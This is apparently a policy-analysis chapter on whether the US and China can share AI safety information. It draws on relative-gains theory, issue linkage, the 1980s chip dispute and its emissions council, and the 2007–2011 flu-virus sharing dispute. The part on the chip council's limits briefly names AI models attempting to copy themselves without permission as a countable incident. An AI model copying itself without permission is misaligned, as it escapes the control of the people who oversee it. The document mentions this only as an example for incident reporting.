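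Whether the economic stakes can be divided also depends on how officials see the economic prize. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump as saying of AI in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." If winning in AI decides everything else, the economic prize is as hard to share as survival, and trade concessions such as soybean purchases can't make up for losing it.

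### Grieco's formula for relative gains

The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the concern with relative gains as a formula in 1988. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, explains and criticises it. In simpler notation, the value U of a deal to a state is:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. If k is 1, every unit the rival gains beyond the state's own gain cancels one unit of that gain. Lieshout assumes that a state accepts a deal when U is above zero and refuses it when U is below zero.

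Suppose the country ahead in AI could share a test method with the country behind. Using invented numbers, the leader would gain 4, because accidents abroad would become less likely, and the follower would gain 6. If k is the weight each country gives to the difference between their gains, the deal is worth 4 − 2k to the leader and 6 + 2k to the follower. The leader refuses if k exceeds 2, while the follower accepts however large k is.

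If the follower pays the leader 1 through a tariff cut, both gain 5, so the gap disappears and k no longer matters. Even a payment of ½ would raise the leader's threshold from 2 to 4.5.

Alternatively, suppose there is no payment, but sharing the method also spares each side a loss of 10 from an AI catastrophe. The gains become 14 and 16. The deal is then worth 14 − 2k to the leader, which now refuses only if k exceeds 7. The gap is still 2, but it matters less because the leader gains more from the deal.

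| Deal | Leader gains | Follower gains | Leader refuses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method alone | 4 | 6 | k > 2 |
| With a tariff cut worth ½ | 4.5 | 5.5 | k > 4.5 |
| With a tariff cut worth 1 | 5 | 5 | never |
| Without a tariff cut, but sparing each a loss of 10 | 14 | 16 | k > 7 |

Critics claim that framing AI as economic security raises k, while others claim that it makes the tariff cut available. Both can be true. Suppose k is 1 when officials present AI as a common hazard and 3 when they present it as an economic or military matter. If we ignore the shared loss, the leader shares the method under the common-hazard framing without asking for anything in return. It refuses under the military framing, and under the economic framing it shares if it gets the tariff cut. The economic framing therefore helps cooperation compared with the military framing, but compared with the common-hazard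 framing it only makes the leader require a tariff cut for a method it would have shared anyway.

The framing can also affect which losses officials count. An official responsible for market share may leave out the loss of 10, since preventing catastrophes is another department's job. The leader then refuses to share at any k above 2, although counting that loss would justify sharing at any k up to 7. Rivals may agree more easily that they would all lose from a pathogen than from a runaway model, because loss of control remains the most debated danger, according to the July GCSP article.

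Lieshout found that Grieco's formula is more lenient than Grieco's own description of it. Grieco wrote that a state will turn down or limit an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining relatively more. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignores what happens if the state refuses. A state may resent an ally's larger share and still join the alliance because it would otherwise face destruction. The loss of 10 in the example is one way to account for the consequences of refusing. With AI, a rival that is refused a method might work it out a few months later anyway, in which case the leader's refusal denies it much less than 6.

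The model leaves out a good deal more:

- Nobody can observe k, which reflects the rivalry as well as the framing.
- A treasury, a chip company and a safety institute in the same country would probably put different numbers on the same deal.
- The follower could take the method and then restore the tariff.
- The shared benefit may be smaller than it looks. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, found that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

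### What changes with more than two states

When the model has only two states, denying something to the rival always improves the leader's relative position. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when more states are involved.

Adding a third state to the example shows why. The leader still gains 4 and the follower 6, while the third state takes no part and gains nothing. If the leader compares itself equally with both, their average gain is 3, and the deal is worth 4 − k(3 − 4) = 4 + k. The more the leader cares about gaps, the more it wants the deal, because refusing would deny the follower an advantage of 2 but give up the leader's own advantage of 4 over the third state.

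Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the relative-gains problem, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result does not depend on them (both in Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*). Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, adds that a government should take into account that economic conflict can make a potential enemy more threatening.

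This is only modestly reassuring for AI, because the United States and China compare themselves mainly with each other. If the leader ignores the third state, the deal is again worth 4 − 2k. Snidal allowed that relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. His result is more relevant to a country such as Singapore, which is not competing for first place and has less reason to mind whether the United States or China gains more from its research.

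### The cost of linking safety to trade

The tariff cut in the example is a case of issue linkage, tying agreement on one matter to concessions on another. Linkage can make a deal possible, but it also exposes the deal to disputes over other matters. In *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, McGinnis (1986) proved that players in several repeated prisoner's dilemmas can sustain cooperation by linking the games, even in a game where cooperation would not be rational by itself, but also found that such cooperation is "often very brittle".

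Another invented example shows both effects. Suppose a government gives next year's gains half the weight of this year's, the following year's a quarter, and so on. All future years together then count as much as this year, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The government will keep an agreement if the gain from cheating once is less than the value of one year of the agreement.

Suppose a safety agreement is worth 4 a year to a government, but cheating on it would gain 6. The agreement fails by itself. A trade agreement worth 12 a year, with the same gain from cheating, holds. If the two governments link the agreements so that cheating on either ends both, a government that cheats might as well cheat on both and gain 12. Keeping both is worth 16 a year, so the safety agreement now holds along with the trade agreement.

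Then a dispute reduces the value of the trade agreement to 7. By itself it would survive, since 7 is still more than the 6 from cheating on it. But the linked pair is now worth 11, less than the 12 from cheating on both, so both agreements collapse.

Something similar may have happened with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed very large numbers of Americans. In 2025 the Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods over China's role in supplying the chemicals used to make it. *China firmly committed to global drug-control cooperation* (2026), a commentary from China's state news agency, Xinhua, says that these tariffs "severely impacted" cooperation on drug control, and that cooperation recovered after Trump and Xi met in October 2025 and the United States eased the tariffs.

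The dates fit this account. In November 2025 China added 13 chemicals used to make fentanyl-related drugs to its export control list for the United States, Mexico and Canada, and in May 2026 it added three more, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports. In August 2026 Chinese police arrested 21 suspects in a joint drug case with the FBI. China tightened its controls again in September, days before Xi visited the White House, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026).

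Xinhua has an obvious reason to blame American tariffs, and it gives no figures for the damage. Even so, the case suggests that China was willing to let a trade dispute affect cooperation against a drug that kills people in the United States. Letting a trade dispute disrupt a channel for reporting AI incidents could do more harm, because a warning about a runaway model is useful only if it arrives in time, while police can often resume a delayed investigation.

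Governments can protect a safety channel by keeping other disputes out of it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent's September proposal for the system did not include chip export controls. Lohmann (1997) showed in *Linkage Politics* that linking punishments across domestic and international cooperation can reinforce both, but that a breach in one can also bring down the other. Lohmann therefore identified conditions in which governments do better to keep the two separate.

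Lipson noted that when separate bureaucracies handle separate subjects, cooperation within each subject tends to strengthen over time while the connections between subjects weaken. By that reasoning, a treasury that handles both tariffs and AI incidents can more easily trade one for the other, but a quarrel over one can also spread more easily to the other. Keeping safety separate has a drawback as well, because the follower can no longer offer a tariff cut to make up for its larger gain. A government might use trade to reach agreement on an incident channel, then hand the channel to technical staff who stay in contact whatever happens to tariffs.

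### Three tests for the cases

Scholars have had trouble showing that issue linkage works. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found suggestive case studies and a few indirect statistical tests, but no direct and systematic evidence. One difficulty is establishing whether negotiators had linked two issues. The effect of a framing is at least as hard to isolate, so each case below needs three tests.

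If the framing affects cooperation, joint work should change after officials change the framing, while the rivalry stays much the same. The fentanyl case is weak evidence for this. The United States eased its tariffs when the two presidents met, so either the tariff cut or generally better relations could explain the recovery in joint work.

**Comparison of channels.** Two countries often cooperate through several offices at once, and officials may frame one subject as economic security and another as public health or science. If joint work falls only on subjects framed as economic security, rivalry between the countries cannot alone explain the fall. The subjects compared should be about equally sensitive, because governments would share weather data more freely than cyber test results under any framing.

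**Rival explanations.** China may have been stepping up its drug enforcement anyway. Its drug controls also covered exports to Mexico and Canada, and in January 2026 Chinese leads helped Myanmar break up a major drug-making operation, according to Xinhua. The nuclear cases that Sears studied also have a rival explanation. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping others from getting the bomb. If they are right, the United States and China could work together more on AI once each believes that the other's accidents can hurt it, even if both still treat the technology as an economic asset.

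## The US–Japan chip dispute and the industry council it left behind

In the 1980s American officials began to describe a Japanese lead in computer chips as a threat to national security, although Japan was an ally. The dispute lasted about ten years and left behind an industry council through which chipmakers from both countries, and later from China, agreed to limit their emissions of some very strong greenhouse gases.

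### How memory chips became a security matter

The dispute centred on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard chips that hold a computer's working data. One company's DRAM is almost interchangeable with another's, so makers compete hard on price. According to *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (Defense Science Board, 1987), a report by a Pentagon advisory panel, American firms that sold chips to other companies went from holding nearly 100% of the market for the newest DRAM to less than 5% in little more than a decade. Most of that business went to Japan. American companies accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, often below cost.

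Washington first handled the dispute as a trade complaint. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) describes how the American chipmakers' association filed a petition in 1985 about barriers to the Japanese market, and how the Commerce Department opened its own dumping case to gain bargaining power. In July 1986 the two governments reached an agreement in which Japan undertook to stop dumping in the United States and other countries. In *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan also recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign-owned companies would win slightly more than 20% of Japanese chip sales within five years.

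The two sides went on to argue about how far this expectation bound Japan. In March 1987 President Ronald Reagan announced tariffs of 100% on $300 million of Japanese imports, saying Japan had broken the agreement. Irwin notes that the United States had not retaliated against Japan in this way since the Second World War. The governments dropped the dumping provisions when they renegotiated the agreement in 1991, but kept the market-share target. The foreign share reached 20.2% at the end of 1992.

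Security arguments entered the dispute after Fujitsu, a Japanese computer maker, announced in October 1986 that it would buy Fairchild Semiconductor, a struggling Silicon Valley pioneer, for about $200 million. The Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987) describes the fight that followed inside the Reagan administration. Michael Smith, the deputy US trade representative, argued that economic security was as vital as weapons. "We can't be a world power if we don't make our own semiconductors," he told the committee that reviewed foreign investments. Another official called the national security issue "a red herring", since Fairchild was not directly involved in any classified projects and already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled oil services company.

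Washington had no legal means to block the sale, though people often say it did so. Schlumberger gave up in March 1987 because of political opposition, as the Los Angeles Times' *Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled* (1987) reported. The next year, Congress passed the Exon-Florio provision, which lets the president prohibit a foreign takeover that threatens national security, according to a White House statement published by The American Presidency Project. The chip dispute therefore meets Salter's test of securitization, which is whether the executive gains new powers.

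The fight over Fairchild is also a rare case of different framings under the same rivalry. The Treasury, the State Department and nearly all the administration's economists wanted to allow the sale as an ordinary investment, while the Commerce Department, the trade office and part of the Pentagon wanted to stop it as a security matter. All of them faced the same Japanese competition, so the framing probably made a difference, but it was not the only influence. Schlumberger's own purchase of Fairchild in the late 1970s had caused no such uproar, and France, unlike Japan, was not taking over the memory-chip market. Supply was also a specific worry, because Fujitsu and Fairchild both made a type of chip that Cray, the leading American supercomputer company, depended on.

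The Defense Science Board made the fullest version of the security case in February 1987. It argued that American forces relied on better technology to win, and that this technology relied on electronics, which relied on chips. Leadership in chips depended on high-volume production, which only the commercial market could support, and American firms were losing that market. The Pentagon bought less than 10% of the world's chips by value, too little to sustain the industry. The board feared that supplies might fail in wartime and that the Soviet Union might obtain advanced technology more easily if production moved overseas, though it did not expect Japan to attack anyone.

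The board recommended a manufacturing research consortium open only to American-owned firms, with the Pentagon contributing about $200 million a year for five years. The administration at first opposed the idea, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*. The result was SEMATECH, a partnership of 14 American chipmakers and the Defense Department. It aimed to lead the world in chip manufacturing by 1993, the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) reported.

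### How the dispute turned into a council

The 1986 agreement had been renewed and was due to expire in July 1996. Japan saw no need to extend it because, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *The Japan-U.S. Semiconductor Arrengement*, it had already opened the market and prevented dumping. The United States still wanted some way to monitor the market, but it had less to fear by then. President Bill Clinton noted in his *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Agreement* (Clinton, 1996) that the American industry had become the world leader again.

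On 2 August 1996 the American and Japanese industry associations agreed to set up what became the World Semiconductor Council. Associations from Europe and South Korea joined them at the first meeting, in Hawaii in April 1997. The members said that their industry was moving "from confrontation to competition and harmony", in a statement reprinted in Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor Council promotes cooperation on trade* (1997). Governments set up a parallel annual meeting to hear the council's recommendations.

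An association could join the council only if its government had abolished tariffs on chips or had committed to doing so. *WSC opens membership to Taiwan and China* (Semiconductor Digest, 1998) reported that the council offered Taiwan and China associate membership on that condition in 1998. Taiwan's association was a member by 1999. *Group set to join world council* (Liu, 2006) reported that China's association signed a memorandum in June 2006 that invited it to apply, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives 2006 as the year it joined.

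The security framing explains at most part of this cooperation. The rivalry had weakened before the cooperation grew, because American companies had recovered. Environmental work was also under way before the council first met. The American and Japanese industries had each started a voluntary plan to reduce the gases, and an international conference on safety and the environment was about to hold its fourth session. But the dispute left the industries with a forum where their leaders met every year, and they used it to turn separate national plans into a common target.

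### The agreement on perfluorinated gases

Chipmakers use perfluorinated compounds (PFCs) to etch circuits into silicon and to clean the chambers used to deposit thin layers of material. Between 10% and 80% of the gas passes through the equipment unreacted, according to the EPA's *Semiconductor Industry*. Over a century, these gases warm the climate on average about 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and they can last 2,000 to 50,000 years in the atmosphere, according to the EPA's announcement of its partnership with American chipmakers.

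In April 1999 the council's five associations agreed to cut total emissions to at least 10% below a baseline by the end of 2010. EPA's *International Activities* gives the baseline as 1995 for all but Korea and Taiwan, whose companies had used hardly any of these gases that year. Korea's baseline was 1997, and Taiwan's was the average of 1997 and 1999. A single baseline would have been far harder on the newcomers than on their older competitors. The target applied to each association as a whole, so individual companies had no quotas.

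Companies calculated their emissions with methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In simplified form:

emissions = gas used × share that passes through unreacted × share not destroyed afterwards

Suppose a factory uses 100 kg of a gas, 60% of it passes through, and exhaust equipment destroys 90% of that. The factory then emits 6 kg. If the gas is 10,000 times as strong as carbon dioxide, those 6 kg equal 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

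In the United States, reporting followed the EPA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the industry association. Each company sent its figures to a third party that both sides had accepted. The third party added them up and gave the EPA only the totals. EPA staff could visit the third party's offices to check individual estimates and methods, but with the company names removed. These precautions were taken because a single company's emissions data had "potential competitive significance". The agreement was voluntary, neither side could enforce it, and either could leave at any time without penalty.

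The council easily beat its target with a 32% cut, according to its joint statement (World Semiconductor Council, 2018). Japan's industry association, JEITA, put Japan's cut at 50.6% from 1995 to 2010. These are the industry's own figures, and they can be wrong. In 2014 the council had to correct its published data after one region found an error in its report, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *GAMS Outcomes* (2014).

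The 32% also leaves out factories run by companies outside the five associations. Members had somewhat more than 90% of world capacity in the late 1990s, but production was moving to places such as China, Malaysia and Singapore. In the mid-2000s, Bartos, Lieberman and Burton, in *Estimating the Impact of Migration to Asian Foundry Production*, expected the non-members' share to reach almost 20% by 2005. They warned that world emissions in 2010 could exceed the level the council had planned for even if every member met its commitment. China's association joined the council in 2006 but did not adopt a goal until 2011.

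| Goal set in | Who took part | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US, Japan, Europe, Korea, Taiwan | Total emissions at least 10% below baseline by 2010 | 32% cut |
| 2011 | The same five and China | Emissions per area of silicon 30% below 2010 by 2020 | 21.6% below by 2017 |
| 2022 | The same six | "PFC reduction rate" of 85% by 2030, up from 82.6% in 2022 | Still running |

The second goal was looser than the first because it allowed total emissions to rise with production. They rose 3.9% between 2010 and 2017. Together with the fall in emissions per area, this implies that members processed about a third more silicon. China's entry may not explain the looser goal. Its fast-growing industry would have had good reason to resist a fixed cap, but the other members were growing too and had already made the cheaper cuts.

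The economic interest that had driven the trade dispute also gave competing chipmakers reasons to cooperate. They had no substitute for the gases, and the memorandum warned that restrictions could affect their ability to compete. A Japanese paper on the website of METI, the trade ministry, suggests that the voluntary programme helped keep the industry out of European rules on fluorinated gases.

### The council during the chip controls

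The council has met every year since 1997, including since 2022, while the United States has restricted chip sales to China. In May 2025 it met in Qingdao, China. Nanxiang Chen of Yangtze Memory Technologies chaired the meeting, according to the World Semiconductor Council (2025) joint statement, although the United States had put his company on an export blacklist in December 2022. The thirtieth meeting was in Geneva in June 2026. Lisa Su, head of the American chip designer AMD, led the US delegation, and Li Wei of China Key System led the Chinese one. The next meeting is due in Shanghai in May 2027.

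The World Semiconductor Council (2026) joint statement covers the 2030 gas goal, a common formula for water reuse, workplace safety data, counterfeit chips, encryption rules and tariffs. Only five of the six associations supplied safety data. Members plan to develop common methods for measuring PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, while asking governments for exemptions from restrictions on these chemicals. The statement does not mention export controls.

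Work on subsidies has gone less well. After reviewing 42 support programmes for chipmakers in two rounds, governments and industry began a third round in 2023, covering 12 more. They held workshops in 2024 and 2025, but the governments gave no sign that they would hold one in 2026, and the governments disagree about what counts as support. The council's environmental work continued while its work on subsidies, the subject closest to economic security, stalled. We would expect this if the economic security framing reduces joint work on the subjects it covers. But subsidies are worth billions to the companies that receive them, so governments might have guarded information about them under any framing.

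### How far the comparison with AI holds

The United States and Japan were allies, and nobody in Washington expected to go to war with Japan. Irwin describes reluctance at the State Department and the National Security Council to call Japan an unfair trader. Rivals with no alliance to protect have less reason to settle. Chinese companies partly answer this objection, because they have stayed in the council even though relations between Washington and Beijing have been much worse than those between Washington and Tokyo in 1987. But what they share there has little to do with the advanced chips that the United States is trying to deny them.

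The case also cannot show whether the United States and Japan would have cooperated on a common danger at the height of their dispute. The industry began to use these gases only in the late 1980s, and the joint target came after the American recovery, so there was hardly any joint work at the time for the security framing to displace.

Greenhouse gases do their damage slowly, so the council could report emissions once a year and correct a mistake the following year. A warning about a runaway AI model would have to come sooner. One tonne of a given gas also does the same harm wherever it escapes, so emissions from different companies could be added together. AI developers have no agreed unit of danger to add up, though they could count particular events, such as attempts by a model to copy itself without permission.

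The council's method of protecting secrets would also be harder to use for AI. Emissions data could have revealed something about a company's production, so it was safe to share only after a third party had combined many firms' figures. The American agreement covered 21 manufacturers, but far fewer companies build the most advanced AI models. If only two took part and the published total was nine incidents, a company that had reported two would know that its competitor had reported seven. Totals would also help little in an emergency, when the other government would need to know which model was involved and what it could do.

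## Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses and the 2011 settlement

The chipmakers could report only total emissions because nobody needed to know which factory had released a gas, but influenza laboratories need the virus itself and details of the patient it came from. Countries had been sending such samples to an international network for more than fifty years when Indonesia stopped in December 2006, during worldwide alarm about bird flu. Governments did not agree on new terms for sharing them until 2011.

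### How the influenza network works

Influenza viruses change faster than many other viruses, so laboratories have to keep checking which ones are spreading. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has coordinated this work since 1952, according to *Data, disease and diplomacy*. There are four steps:

1. A national laboratory tests specimens from patients.
2. It sends influenza viruses to a WHO collaborating centre, which compares them with viruses from other countries and assesses the danger.
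3. Laboratories in the network turn selected viruses into candidate vaccine viruses, which grow well enough for mass production.
4. Companies use these to make vaccines.

By 2016 the network had 152 laboratories, including national centres in 113 countries, according to WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017). Every country could use the network's warnings, but few could make vaccines. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) notes that vaccine factories were concentrated in Australia, Europe, Japan and North America. The network ran largely on trust, according to *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)*, and no treaty obliged anyone to send samples.

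### Why Indonesia stopped

H5N1 is a bird flu that sometimes infects people, many of whom die. By late 2006 Indonesia had reported more human cases and deaths than any other country. That year an Australian journalist told the Indonesian health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, that an Australian company was trying to develop a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had sent to WHO's virus-sharing network. WHO's guidelines required the country of origin to consent before a virus left the network. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without such consent (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*).

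Companies offered the new vaccines to Indonesia at commercial prices, which the government said it could not afford for more than 220 million people. Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples and said it would resume only if WHO formally recognised the viruses as Indonesian and developing countries got better access to vaccines.

Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory, drawing on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives countries control over their genetic resources. Fidler found the basic claim of sovereignty plausible, since no treaty then in force required countries to share influenza samples. He was less convinced by the comparison with biodiversity, because the convention protects plants and animals that a country has looked after, whereas H5N1 had spread into Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

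WHO's revised health regulations, which took effect in June 2007, didn't settle whether countries had to share virus samples. They require countries to provide "public health information" about possible international emergencies but never expressly mention samples. The United States argued that the duty covered viruses. Under the opposing interpretation, "information" means facts and knowledge, so a country could report an outbreak fully and still keep the virus.

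Indonesia shared no H5N1 samples for most of 2007 and resumed only some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. Meanwhile, scientists could not properly track how the virus was changing in the country with the most cases. They also lacked material to update diagnostic tests and prepare vaccines against the Indonesian strain, which was more virulent than others. The harm from this gap is hard to judge because the next pandemic, in 2009, came from a different virus, H1N1.

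### Did the alarm help to break the sharing?

Elbe argues that governments contributed to the dispute by securitizing H5N1, in the Copenhagen School's sense of the term. In 2005 Barack Obama, then a senator, and a colleague warned in the *New York Times* that a bird flu pandemic could threaten the security of governments around the world. A British emergency-planning office called bird flu as serious a threat as terrorism. The alarm had benefits, as donors pledged US$2.7 billion for preparedness and more than 140 countries drew up pandemic plans.

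But it also started a rush for scarce vaccines and antiviral drugs. Supari recalled trying to buy the antiviral Tamiflu for Indonesian patients in 2005 and finding that rich countries with no human cases had stockpiled it. She concluded that rich countries would also get a vaccine first, even if companies made it from a poor country's virus.

The alarm made Indonesia's samples valuable too. Western countries had no human cases at first, so they needed foreign viruses to make vaccines, and they most wanted protection against the more virulent Indonesian strain. Supari wrote that she was "happy" to learn this because it meant "bargaining power". According to Elbe, a routine exchange between laboratories became a negotiation between governments, each of which began to calculate its national interest.

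A simpler explanation than security is that the system was unfair. In *One world, one health*, the virologist Malik Peiris says that a company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, Indonesia could not afford it, and the government "understandably, got very upset". But unfairness alone does not explain the timing, because the network had worked in much the same way for decades. The foreign vaccine was a new provocation, but it was also a product of the alarm over H5N1, since governments had not prepared vaccines against that virus before.

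The dispute was about more than price. In February 2007, WHO offered Indonesia better laboratories and as much vaccine as it needed, but Supari refused. She did not want Indonesia to depend on charity, and demanded vaccines as a right that came with sharing viruses. Her refusal fits Elbe's account of the samples as a bargaining chip, but domestic politics may also explain it. Some Indonesian officials told a researcher that she was using the dispute to distract from other failures, and others pointed out that standing up to the West was popular. Western governments also had a reason to hold firm, as they did not want to reward "viral blackmail", according to *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests*.

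Elbe himself reports that although Thailand, Brazil and India supported Indonesia, no other country formally stopped sharing viruses, and none did so during the 2009 pandemic. This counts against both explanations. Other developing countries faced the same alarm and similarly poor access to vaccines, so neither was enough to cause a refusal. Indonesia differed in having the most cases, an especially valuable strain and a minister willing to use it as leverage.

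A virus this deadly would probably have set off a rush for drugs even if officials had called it only a health problem. Elbe notes that governments could have relied more on quarantine and contact tracing, and that fear of the virus put them under pressure to be seen taking the strongest possible action. The framing therefore probably had some effect, but these points do not show how much of the rush was due to the language and how much to the danger. Most plausibly, Indonesia's grievance came from unequal access, and the alarm gave it leverage to press that grievance.

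The issue was framed as health security, but Indonesia's response was closer to economic security because it treated the virus as a national resource that foreign companies had exploited. One country's security policy can therefore lead another to guard an asset it used to give away.

### The 2011 framework

WHO's 194 member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework on 24 May 2011 (WHO, *Influenza*, 2024). The text, which negotiators had agreed in April, puts sharing viruses and sharing benefits "on an equal footing" (WHO, *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, 2011). The United States had resisted this kind of issue linkage. In 2008 Mike Leavitt, then US health secretary, wrote that "world health should not be the subject of barter".

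Laboratories inside the network exchange viruses under one standard contract. Anyone outside it who receives a virus with pandemic potential has to sign a different contract with WHO, which tracks shipments through a public online system. What the recipient owes depends on what it does:

| Recipient | Minimum promise | Contracts signed |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and antiviral makers | Two items from a list of six | 15 |
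| Makers of other products, such as test kits | One item from a similar list | 2 |
| Universities and research institutes | None, though they are asked to consider contributing | 76 |

The counts are from WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, and the total has since passed 100. Research institutes do not have to give anything, but 29 have offered to, mostly training.

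Under the model contract that WHO annexed to the framework, a vaccine maker can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line. It can also reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. WHO may agree to a different share for either option, from 5% to 20%. A company that chose to donate 10% and reserve 10%, and then made 200 million doses, would donate 20 million and reserve another 20 million. The other options are to donate or reserve antiviral drugs, or to license technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

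The contracts covered about 350 million doses by 2016. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* now puts the amount at about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. But the contracts bind companies, and a government could still keep the vaccine at home. The 2016 reviewers therefore recommended asking countries with vaccine factories to commit to letting companies export WHO's doses as they produced them.

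Companies that use the network also make yearly payments that together equal half of its running costs. Those costs were about US$56.5 million in 2010, so the companies owe about US$28 million a year in total. They have paid US$350 million so far. WHO spends most of this money on laboratories, planning and other preparations in countries where these are weak, and has supported 86 countries.

Governments have a weaker duty. They "should" send viruses from all cases of H5N1 and similar strains, "as feasible". A country that sends a virus also consents to its onward transfer under the contracts. The framework recognises states' sovereignty over their biological resources, as Indonesia wanted, but it distributes benefits according to risk and need. A country therefore cannot set its own terms for sending a sample, which makes it harder to reopen negotiations during the next outbreak.

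### Did sharing recover?

Virus sharing recovered unevenly. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in China in 2013, Chinese scientists immediately released the genetic sequences of the first viruses, according to *GISAID*. The 2016 reviewers found that virus sharing generally worked well, but that some countries had shared fewer viruses with pandemic potential since 2013. WHO was studying why. In *WHO PIP Framework Review Group 2016* (2016), GISAID, which runs a database of influenza sequences, observed a "stark contrast" between how promptly countries shared sequences and how promptly they shared viruses.

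The contracts apply only to physical material, so a company that makes a vaccine from a sequence in a public database owes WHO nothing under them. In 2013 laboratories used the H7N9 sequences to make candidate vaccine viruses within weeks, without waiting for a shipment of the virus. The reviewers wanted governments to consider bringing sequences into the framework.

Even with this gap, developing countries got more in 2011 than they had in the previous half-century. The alarm plausibly hindered sharing in 2007, but it may also have helped bring about the better arrangement, after more than four years of dispute, by giving rich countries a strong reason to want the samples back.

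### The annex to the pandemic agreement

The 2011 framework covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential. Governments tried to extend the idea to other diseases in the WHO Pandemic Agreement. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted this legally binding agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Governments left the terms for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and a resolution of the same day, reproduced in The World and Japan Database (2025), set up a working group to negotiate the annex.

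The group did not finish in time for the May 2026 assembly, which gave it another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing proposals from African countries and the EU. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep samples and sequences and when a user's obligations begin. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum requirements that WHO would use in later negotiations with companies. More than 80 countries had submitted draft contracts by December 2025.

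In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover, including whether to exclude influenza viruses, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) reports that after another round in November, governments reaffirmed their aim to finish the annex for the May 2027 assembly. Twenty years after Indonesia's refusal, they still have not agreed on what the user of a sequence owes the country that found the virus.

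### What carries over to AI

Governments that want to exchange AI evaluation results or incident data could agree, before a serious incident happens, on what each side gets in return. Indonesia's bargaining position improved as the world grew more afraid, and a government with the only records of a dangerous AI failure would be in a similar position. In return for reporting a flaw, a government could receive something other than money, such as first access to the repair or the other side's analysis of what went wrong.

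Negotiators would also have to define what they are sharing. The dispute over "public health information" could easily recur if two governments promised to exchange "information" about AI incidents. One might expect the model's full activity logs, while the other sent a one-page summary. The missing rules on genetic sequences also suggest that a definition that fits today's technology may soon leave out the most useful data.

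The comparison with AI fails on relative gains. Indonesia had no lead over rivals to lose by sharing its H5N1 samples. Foreign companies could profit from the samples, but Indonesia wanted a share of the resulting vaccines. AI evaluation results and incident reports can give a rival a direct advantage, and no share of the benefits makes up for that if the reporting state cares mainly about staying ahead.

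Vaccine makers also accepted the contracts because they needed the viruses. An AI company can build and sell a model without its competitors' incident reports, so it has less reason to pay for them.

Secrecy is also easier with AI. Viruses cross borders, and Supari could not be sure of controlling Indonesia's. She wanted a US Navy laboratory out of the country partly because she suspected that samples were leaving through it. An AI failure inside a company's data centre may leave no trace abroad. The influenza model fits better once malicious code written by an AI system has spread to computers in several countries. Other governments can then collect copies themselves, so the first to find the code gains little by keeping it secret, unless it hopes to use the code as a weapon.

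## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already tried to cooperate on malicious code. In September 2015 they promised not to hack each other's companies to help their own, and they set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline. Less than three years later, American trade officials concluded that China had broken the promise.

### Spying for the state and theft for companies

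American agencies also hack foreign governments, so Washington could not object to all Chinese hacking without condemning itself. According to Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, Washington held that every state spies for national security and should expect others to do so, but that hacking private companies for commercial gain is illegitimate. In 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect in a huge data theft from the US government's personnel office, but added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

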